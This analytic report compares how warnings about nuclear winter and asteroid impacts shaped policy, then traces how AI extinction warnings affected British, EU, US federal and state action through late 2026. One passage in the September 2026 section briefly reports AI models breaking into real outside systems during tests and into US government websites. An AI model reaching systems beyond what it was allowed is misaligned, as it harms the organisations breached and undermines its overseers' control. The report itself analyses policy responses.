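The 1983 calculation had obvious weaknesses. It treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, used rough averages for the amount of smoke, and left out the oceans, which store heat and would moderate the cooling. Researchers working for the Pentagon later examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities and found that wildfires there would produce between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke than the comparable 1983 estimate, depending on the month. But in other scenarios most of the smoke would come from cities, so this finding did not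 settle how much smoke a nuclear war would produce.

In December 1984 the National Academy of Sciences found a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern hemisphere, but said nobody could yet predict them accurately. Many later models produced less cooling. The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016) describes the revised prediction as closer to "nuclear autumn". But Scouras and colleagues found that most studies still predicted significant global effects, and that nobody had disproved the central claim.

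Critics also questioned Sagan's motives, since he already opposed the arms race. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, distrusted his use of the media, and hardline anticommunists founded the George C. Marshall Institute to oppose scientists who favoured arms control. Some government scientists privately shared Sagan's concern. An internal 1983 study by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory projected that land could cool by up to 30°C, according to an account reproduced in Portside (2024). Unredacted's *Weekend Read* (2022) reports that two of Sagan's co-authors, who worked for NASA, faced pressure not to present their work.

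### Whether nuclear winter affected arms control

The best evidence of influence comes from the Soviet side. In a Retro Report documentary, the physicist Frank von Hippel says the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about nuclear war. The historian Paul Rubinson, whose work Knoblauch reviews, concludes that some Soviet leaders listened while Congress mostly did not. In 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate a class of missiles.

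But the United States had first proposed eliminating those missiles in 1981, before anyone had heard of nuclear winter, and Gorbachev had a failing economy to rescue. He may have been sincerely worried about nuclear winter and still have signed the treaty for other reasons. The treaty also left most of both arsenals in place, and the two countries made most of their reductions after the Cold War ended. By 2017 they had fewer than 15,000 warheads, according to Lethal Heating's *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017), which was still far above Sagan's threshold.

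Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that the theory of nuclear winter had a significant effect on arms reductions. The historian Lawrence Badash concluded that it did little to shape policy. Official interest largely disappeared after 1991. From 2007 onwards, scientists published new studies about a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. Congress held no hearings on these studies, but it ordered a new scientific review in the defence act for 2021.

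### The first proposals to search for asteroids

Advocates of an asteroid search asked for much less. Astronomers wanted to find asteroids more than a kilometre wide that might cross the Earth's path, because an impact by one could dim sunlight worldwide and ruin harvests. In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, Chapman (1998) put the odds of such an impact at about one in a few thousand per century.

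In 1989 the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison published a book on the danger of asteroid impacts, and Morrison briefed a group of members of Congress. That March an asteroid passed within 430,000 miles of the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only after its closest approach. The following year Congress told NASA to study how to find and deflect such objects. The resulting NASA report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), proposed a network of telescopes that would finish the search in about 25 years instead of centuries.

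Little happened at first. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, held a hearing in 1993, where he admitted that no member's friends, relatives or constituents had ever died in an impact. Morrison recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that there was very little support outside the committee.

### Jupiter, Hollywood and a false alarm

In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left marks as large as the Earth. The same week, Brown's committee called for NASA to catalogue, within ten years and "to the extent practicable", every comet and asteroid over a kilometre wide that crosses the Earth's orbit. The collision was a focusing event in Kingdon's sense, and it helped that the committee already had a plan and a chairman who cared about the subject.

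However, it did not produce the money. A committee led by the geologist Eugene Shoemaker recommended two new telescopes in 1995, as part of a 15-year programme that would cost about $60 million. Morrison (2000) recalled in *NEO News* that NASA effectively rejected the plan in its covering letter to Congress.

The subject returned to the news in March 1998, when an astronomer announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, might hit the Earth in 2028. Newspapers around the world reported it, and other astronomers ruled out a collision within a day. Chapman told Congress that they could have done so months earlier if anyone had had time to check the data. The film *Deep Impact*, about a comet heading for the Earth, opened in May, and Chapman believed that within two weeks it had earned more than the entire search would cost.

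At a House hearing on 21 May 1998, NASA committed to finding 90% of the large asteroids within ten years. *Asteroids* (1998), a NASA memo on the hearing, says the agency had doubled its search budget to $3 million a year. The subcommittee's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, criticised NASA for spending too little, and he and a colleague told each witness to write a two-page plan of action.

NASA had put the 90% goal in its strategic plan before the hearing, and the press had already reported extra funding, which weakens the case that Hollywood prompted the commitment. *Armageddon*, the year's other asteroid film, came out in July, too late to have prompted it. Morrison linked the change to the false alarm and several television documentaries, though he was unsure of the order of events. Better detectors had also made the search easier. The publicity may have hastened a decision that NASA was already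 close to making.

The search succeeded. Astronomers had found about 245 of the large asteroids by May 1998 and 701 by December 2006. NASA narrowly missed its deadline at the end of 2008, but by 2025 it had found about 95% of them, according to the House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025).

### The 2005 mandate

Congress then turned to smaller asteroids, which could destroy a region but not civilisation. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) mentions "recent press accounts" of near misses, unusually direct evidence that lawmakers had noticed the coverage. The committee's 2025 history instead attributes the law to a 2003 recommendation by a NASA team of scientists. The coverage and the recommendation may both have contributed, but the committee may also have cited the news to justify a bill it already wanted.

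Rohrabacher's first bill, in 2004, made no progress. His second passed the committee by voice vote, and Congress included a version of it in a larger NASA law in December 2005. The law required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide within 15 years. A NASA official had told Congress in 2002 that such a goal was premature.

The committee's bill had proposed $20 million a year for the first two years. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Near-Earth Objects* (2007) records that NASA's search budget was $4.1 million a year, and that the agency told Congress that year it could not afford to start a new programme. By late 2024, four years after the deadline, astronomers had found only about 44% of these objects. The National Academies blamed inadequate funding.

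NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will cost $1.2 billion. The Space Review reported in May 2025 that it could launch as early as autumn 2027. In *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), NASA's Office of Inspector General expects the telescope to need 10 to 12 years to meet the target, so NASA would finish in the late 2030s at the earliest, nearly two decades late.

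### Why the results differed

| | Nuclear winter | Large asteroids |
|---|---|---|
| Visible event | None, only a television film | Comet impacts on Jupiter |
| Remedy | Cutting arsenals by about 97% | Telescopes, about $60 million over 15 years |
| Organised opponents | The Reagan administration and anticommunist scientists | None, though NASA was reluctant to pay |
| Agreement among experts | Disputes over the size of the effect and the remedy | Broad agreement on the danger and the need for a search |
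| Main result | Hearings, reports and research | About 95% found |

Every feature that should matter in theory favoured the asteroid campaign, so comparing the two campaigns cannot show which features made the difference. A case with a cheap remedy and powerful opponents would help to separate the effects of these features. Within the asteroid programme, the cheap search for large asteroids came close to meeting its deadline, while the expensive search for smaller ones fell far behind. The danger was of the same kind, the same agency was responsible for both searches, and no industry objected to either. This suggests that cost matters even without opponents, but smaller asteroids also threaten fewer people and are harder to find, which may explain some of the difference.

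Two cases also cannot show how often such campaigns succeed. Historians write about campaigns that became famous, so a warning that reporters ignored might never be included in the comparison. No one can observe what NASA would have done if the comet had missed Jupiter, or what Gorbachev would have done if Sagan had stayed silent.

Heavy coverage does not guarantee a law. Nuclear winter had a celebrity scientist, a huge television audience and a mass movement, yet Congress did not adopt the movement's main demand. The asteroid search shows that governments can act on a global danger before it has killed people. The 2005 law also shows that advocates' work does not end when a bill passes.

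Warnings about AI extinction have more in common with warnings about nuclear winter than with those about asteroids. Experts disagree about the danger, a slowdown would be expensive, and wealthy companies would fight it. Advocates could ask for a cheap programme more like the asteroid search, such as a public office that tests frontier models. Legislators might approve it as easily as they approved the asteroid search, but it might reduce the risk much less. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid, they can usually calculate decades ahead whether it will hit the Earth, while nobody can yet make a comparable prediction by testing an AI model.

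## AI warnings and government action from 2023 to 2025

Britain created a public office to test frontier models in November 2023, less than eight months after the pause letter. By then Britain's prime minister and the president of the European Commission had both repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction in speeches, and Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The warnings may have contributed to these events, but ChatGPT had come out only a few months before the warnings, and governments might have acted because of its release alone.

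### How process tracing works

There are too few cases for a statistical study, but researchers can use dates, drafts, speeches and insiders' accounts to reconstruct how each decision was made and check whether the details fit one explanation better than its rivals. Political scientists call this process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests for evaluating such evidence. The table applies them to the claim that the extinction statement led Britain to create its AI Safety Institute.

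| Test | Example of evidence | If the evidence exists | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The prime minister mentions the statement in a speech | Claim slightly more likely | Claim slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The statement reached ministers before they decided | Claim still possible | Claim ruled out |
| Smoking gun | A memo proposes the institute because of the statement | Claim confirmed | Claim somewhat less likely |
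| Doubly decisive | Complete records give the statement as the only reason | Claim confirmed, rivals ruled out | Claim ruled out |

Outsiders rarely see memos or complete records, so most of the evidence on AI policy is either straw-in-the-wind evidence, which makes an explanation somewhat more or less plausible, or hoop evidence, which can rule an explanation out but not confirm it. Collier notes that several pieces of straw-in-the-wind evidence can add up to a good case if they point the same way.

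The main rival explanations for government action are the release of ChatGPT, lobbying by AI companies, and plans that governments already had. More than one can be true. ChatGPT alarmed some of the scientists who then signed the letters, and the executives who signed the extinction statement were also lobbying governments.

### How Britain changed course

The UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, which probably came too late to shape it. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), the government's paper put growth ahead of emerging risks. It called specific rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, "premature". The government then promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to give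 Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage businesses to adopt safe models.

On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* reported that Sunak had never publicly acknowledged such a threat before. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement six days later, so coverage of it cannot explain the £100 million or Sunak's first mention of existential risk.

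One insider account does not fit these dates. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the May meeting, who said Sunak asked the executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak may have seen the declaration before its release, or the sources may have merged two conversations by the time TIME published their account 20 months later. If he did see an early copy, the warning reached him without press coverage.

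Coverage affected what Sunak said next. In STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told broadcasters that people would be "concerned by the reports" of an existential risk and that he wanted to reassure them. But his own view seems to have been unsettled. When asked in June whether he believed in the risk, he talked first about jobs and misuse, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

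His government's actions changed that month too. Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, refocused the taskforce on safety and appointed the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and written an essay for the *Financial Times* called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports that, by Hogarth's account, the essay was the most-read story on the newspaper's website that day. No public record shows that it got him the job, but a government that wanted only to promote British AI would have been unlikely to choose him.

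A House of Lords committee had proposed a summit in 2018, before the warnings, and the three executives suggested one again in May 2023. But the committee wanted to discuss the ethical use of AI, and it thought that many of the fears about AI at the time were "out of kilter with reality". The warnings are an obvious possible explanation for why the proposed subject had changed by 2023. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, soon after the extinction statement.

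In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full. He said nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk, but that leaders had to take it seriously when so many of the technology's biggest developers warned of it. He then announced the AI Safety Institute and said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. The speech is good evidence that the signatures gave Sunak an argument but weaker evidence that they changed his mind, because politicians also look for quotations to support decisions they have already made.

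Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. She does not advocate that framing herself, and argued in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024) that regulators should not neglect the "messier and more mundane" effects of AI on society. She says the release of powerful models in late 2022 and early 2023 set off the fears of extinction, so ChatGPT and the warnings are part of the same chain of causes.

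Other governments' reactions give a rough idea of what Sunak might have done about ChatGPT if scientists had warned only about jobs and bias. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024) places the British summit among the first international initiatives on generative AI, alongside reports from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and a process that the G7 countries began at Hiroshima. The G7 leaders met there more than a week before the extinction statement, so governments would probably have held talks about AI in 2023 even without the statement. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* distinguishes the British summit from the other talks by its "explicit focus on advanced capabilities and extreme risks". There is a much stronger case that the warnings influenced this focus than that they influenced the decision to hold talks at all.

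Sunak probably did not expect the summit to win him many votes. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged it a success that voters were unlikely to notice. The executives' access to Downing Street and Sunak's own interest in technology may have mattered more than public concern. If so, the warnings reached Britain's leader without first persuading voters.

### What Britain's summit and institute achieved

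The summit at Bletchley Park produced a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. Its 29 signatories included the United States, China and the European Union. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the declaration as a political commitment, which means no court can enforce it.

Before the Bletchley Declaration, some campaigners had published *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk. It called an outcome "adequate" if governments acknowledged that risk and agreed in principle to limit the growth of frontier models. Developers would also have to prove that very advanced systems were safe before building or releasing them. The declaration fell short of this standard because it mentions problems of control but not extinction, and it sets no limits on developers.

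The AI Safety Institute had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. TIME reports that officials also asked AI companies for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused, and officials privately conceded that they should never have asked. The institute depends on the companies' goodwill, often keeps its results private and cannot certify that a model is safe. Its tests may have led companies to fix some dangers, but outsiders have little way to check.

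The institute has lasted, as Downs's theory of the issue-attention cycle would predict. The Conservatives lost the July 2024 election, and the institute was still at work when Andy Burnham became Britain's second Labour prime minister since then. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) say in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

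In February 2025, American and British officials moved away from the word "safety". At a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025) reports that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said something very similar days later. That week the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the institute's basic objectives stayed the same.

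In opposition, Kyle called Sunak an "inaction man" and demanded binding rules. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised them for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but the Labour government had introduced no bill to create them by the end of 2025. In office, Kyle spoke of the need for "humility" towards companies that spend more on innovation than the British state does. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing foreign investment. The reversal also fits Walgrave and Van Aelst's theory that politicians respond more freely in opposition.

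### The EU's rules on general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the most important of the strict AI bills, in April 2021, when few people outside the field were discussing extinction from AI. The Act is an exception to the claim in Freethink's article, which is critical of the warnings, that strict AI bills appeared around the world shortly after the alarming coverage of 2023.

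The original proposal for the EU AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. National governments began drafting such rules later in 2021, before ChatGPT and the open letters, so neither can have been the original reason for them. The governments agreed on a version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT was released. Committees of the European Parliament approved stricter obligations on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament followed in June. ChatGPT and the pause letter may have influenced the stricter version, but the extinction statement came after the committees had voted.

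The statement could have influenced the category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the EU added later, in the final negotiations. The category at first covered models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Ritchie and colleagues attribute the category to the trend towards a few very large systems that might play an outsized role in the market. That trend would have been a reason for special rules even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

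One of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without binding anyone, says that international approaches have identified risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the Bletchley Declaration. This is strong evidence that the summit also influenced how the Act describes AI's risks, but it does not show that the summit produced the Act's obligations. France, Germany and Italy signed the declaration in November 2023 but argued later that month against binding rules for foundation models. French and German AI companies had lobbied against such rules.

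Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the Parliament on 13 September 2023. Kayser-Bril points out that she praised the voluntary rules of American AI companies seconds later. She used the statement to support a law that the Commission had already proposed more than two years earlier, and to propose an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change.

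Kayser-Bril adds that she pushed to water down much of the Act a few months later. The Commission's main proposal to loosen it, in November 2025, mostly delayed the rules on high-risk uses. It left in place the obligations for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. This counts against his argument that talk of extinction protected the industry, because the systemic-risk rules apply to the companies whose leaders signed the statement.

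### Washington's hearing and executive order

Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, and suggested that the government license powerful models. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then said that Altman may have had in mind "the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. Congress passed no law on frontier AI from 2023 to 2025.

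Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It covered discrimination, privacy and jobs, among other issues, and required companies to tell the government when they were training models larger than any at the time and to share their safety test results. It listed evading human control through deception among the dangers of such models, so the concern behind the extinction warnings appeared in a binding document.

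Accounts of the order's origins suggest several influences. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found more to worry about. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, a research organisation with funding from a donor concerned about catastrophic AI risk, had helped to draft the reporting requirements. The White House had also published principles for AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. News coverage may have made the order more urgent, but specialists could have supplied its rules on frontier models without that coverage.

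Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. The American AI Safety Institute survived, with strong support from the companies it tested. It has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its British counterpart has also dropped "safety" from its name.

### California, New York and the fight over state laws

The clearest case of people who warned of extinction backing a bill is in California. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties and other catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers whose models caused such harm.

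The number of state senators voting against the bill rose from one in May to nine at the final vote in August, after months of national coverage and lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Meta. The bill still passed comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that a law based on the size of models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The case fits Schattschneider's view that publicity brings in opponents as well as supporters, but the companies would have noticed a bill that threatened them with lawsuits even without news coverage.

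Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control. The veto and the experts' report explain the content of SB 53 better than any surge in media coverage does, although the fight over SB 1047 had already made state legislators familiar with the subject.

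New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Meanwhile, opponents of state regulation tried to get Congress to block such laws. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill with a provision to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had. She said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. After weeks of publicity, the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Most opponents of the provision talked about children, musicians and states' rights, so the vote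 is weak evidence that extinction warnings had influence, but it supports John Lovett's view that publicity is better at stopping things than at moving them forward. In December Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, which he could do without a vote in Congress.

### Did attention produce institutes instead of laws?

One view of these years is that attention to AI risk produced summits and institutes more readily than statutes.

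| Action | Binding on developers | Status at the end of 2025 | Evidence that extinction coverage mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit and UK institute, 2023 | No | Institute renamed and active | Fairly strong for the focus on extreme risks, weak for the decision to act |
| US executive order, 2023 | Yes, on reporting | Revoked | Weak |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, 2024 | Yes | Applied since August 2025 | Weak for the basic rules, moderate for the systemic-risk category |
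| California's SB 1047, 2024 | It would have been | Vetoed | Weak for coverage, strong for the advocates' direct role |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes, mainly on disclosure | Due to take effect in January 2026 | Weak |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes, mainly on disclosure | Signed, with amendments to follow | Weak |

The dates fit this view. Sunak could host a summit and hire researchers without new legislation, and Biden could sign an executive order without Congress. Both acted within eight months of the pause letter, while the first American state law on frontier safety took two and a half years. But legislation on any subject takes longer than a summit, so the delay alone does not show that extinction risk was an unusual case.

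AI laws on other subjects make a better comparison. The Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including those made with AI, became federal law in May 2025, less than a year after its introduction. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. In the month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes. Legislatures could therefore act quickly on AI when a harm had identifiable victims and the remedy had few powerful opponents. The frontier AI bills had powerful opponents, and extinction risk had no identifiable victims, however much the media covered it.

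The summits may also have helped to produce statutes. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to adopt safety frameworks for their most powerful models. Sixteen months later, SB 53 turned a similar promise into an enforceable legal duty. However, legislators may have chosen that duty because the companies had already accepted it, in which case the law may have changed their conduct very little.

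## The September 2026 warnings and the response of Congress

On 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. By early December, Congress had several detailed bills to choose from but had passed no law on frontier AI.

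### How the warning spread

Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares in the company by leaving. The Associated Press covered his resignation the next day in an article that Newsday ran as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his post received more than 100 million views within days.

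Several people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Free Press Journal's *AI Safety Fears Grow As US Lawmakers Push New Rules* quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. These replies probably mattered because a company can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled more easily than a senior safety researcher who is staying.

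Other well-known researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, and Congress had reacted much less. One difference in 2026 was a series of incidents. The day after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached other organisations' real systems during a security test. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the fourth such case. Google and OpenAI made similar disclosures that month, and OpenAI's models had got into US government websites.

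These incidents make it hard to measure coverage of the warning. Lau and colleagues write that the debate over slowing AI dominated American technology policy in September, which suggests that the story lasted for weeks. But new events helped sustain it, and a reporter writing about dangerous AI in late September may well have been writing about OpenAI's agents instead of Coxon's warning. A weekly count of AI stories would therefore not show how quickly interest in his warning faded. The 100 million views on X also cannot show whether the warning set off a media storm, because Walgrave and colleagues' criteria depend on a newspaper's front page.

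### How far the response went

| Type of response | What happened |
|---|---|
| Statements | Dozens of members called for urgent action by 11 September |
| Select committee | Senator Ruben Gallego proposed one, and House Democratic leaders had not decided |
| New bills | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence, and other members published three more proposals by early December |
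| Committee action | None on the leading Senate bill before the election |
| Floor action | Republican senators blocked two requests to pass a bill without a vote |
| Laws | None on frontier AI by 4 December |

Most of the members who made statements were Democrats. The few Republicans among them wanted different things. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said AI needed to flourish and called for prudent policymaking.

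A select committee is a temporary panel that Congress creates for one subject. Gallego publicly proposed one on AI, and Ted Lieu of California privately suggested one to his fellow Democratic leaders. Solender's sources thought the idea had a decent chance if Democrats won the House. The committee would have its own staff and hold hearings on AI, but select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor.

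John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, went further on 16 September and asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to build in a "kill switch" that the companies would control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Express Tribune (2026) reports in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

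Around the end of the month, another Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Neither attempt shows how a majority would have voted. A request for unanimous consent takes a few minutes and lets a senator show concern even if the request is likely to fail. So the response in the first three weeks fits Walgrave and Van Aelst's prediction that politicians respond to news quickly and mostly symbolically.

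### Bills from before and after the warning

By 14 September, members of Congress had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Crediting Coxon with all the bills that members promoted that month would overstate his influence.

| Proposal | Date | Main provisions |
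|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | September 2025 | Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Before the warning | Kill switch, and power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | 23 July 2026 | Public safety frameworks, and no state laws on AI development for three years |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Under negotiation before the warning | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, and limits on state laws |
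| Sanders–Casar bill | After the warning | Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence |
| FRONTIER (revised), MONITOR and SAFE AI | By early December 2026 | New regulator with power to block dangerous models |

The warning gave sponsors of the older bills a chance to promote them. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes how Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed leaders for a vote on theirs. The FRONTIER Act already had three sponsors from each party when Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced it in July.

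The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing an AI bill before Coxon's post, until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. The resignation therefore revived their talks at most, although The News International credits it with uniting the three senators, who had disagreed about AI, behind a single bill.

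A warning does not necessarily prompt the laws that follow it. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI safety laws on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. One set up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and the other set up a register of AI auditors. The state legislature had finished its work in August, so the warning cannot have persuaded legislators to pass the laws.

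The evidence of a response is clearest for the Sanders–Casar bill. Two days after Coxon's post, Sanders said that he and Casar would soon introduce it, and Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition for the bill, confirms that they did. But Sanders already cared about the subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that he had appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that researches AI risks. The warning may have affected the timing of the bill more than Sanders's decision to introduce it.

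### Why leaders did not act

When Coxon posted, the House was due to meet for only four days after 11 September before a six-week recess. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". Even Kennedy told them that passing an AI bill before the election would be impossible, although he thought his own idea might be doable.

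But congressional leaders partly choose what fills the calendar. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of the remaining time on a bill about data centres. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that the Senate passed two other bills by Warner, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. House leaders also had AI bills to consider. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

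Republican leaders did not want to regulate AI. Johnson says in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that fears of AI wiping out humanity are overstated, that companies can police themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Donald Trump called the issue a "hoax" on 14 September and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A Republican who defied Trump would have risked a fight with the White House weeks before an election, for a bill that Trump could veto. Several senators said that the party did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch on 15 September.

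Many Republicans also distrusted the people giving the warnings. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a money grab. Crozier (2026) argues in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic backed organisations that warn about AI. Kayser-Bril had criticised such warnings for protecting the industry from regulation, but some Republicans used a similar suspicion as a reason not to regulate it.

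This suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well, since he gave up his shares to criticise the company. Anthropic's own lobbying is harder to classify, because it wanted the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill to require companies to tell the public about risks from their systems but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions.

The Senate talks are the best test of whether publicity helped or hindered a nearly finished bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), published two days after Coxon's post, reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have imposed a duty of care on companies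 and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports Cruz saying that he was frustrated and that the committee could now take up the bill only after the election. The delay appears to fit Wolfe's finding that heavily covered bills pass more slowly, but it is weak evidence for that finding because the senators had disagreed with Anthropic before the warning and the conflict over state laws was more than a year old. Publicity briefly made agreement seem more likely but did not remove any of these obstacles.

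Disputes over jurisdiction mattered less. Some members privately objected that a select committee would take subjects away from existing committees, but most of Solender's sources said the idea had wide support. Even without a select committee, Congress could vote on the bills that existing committees had already approved.

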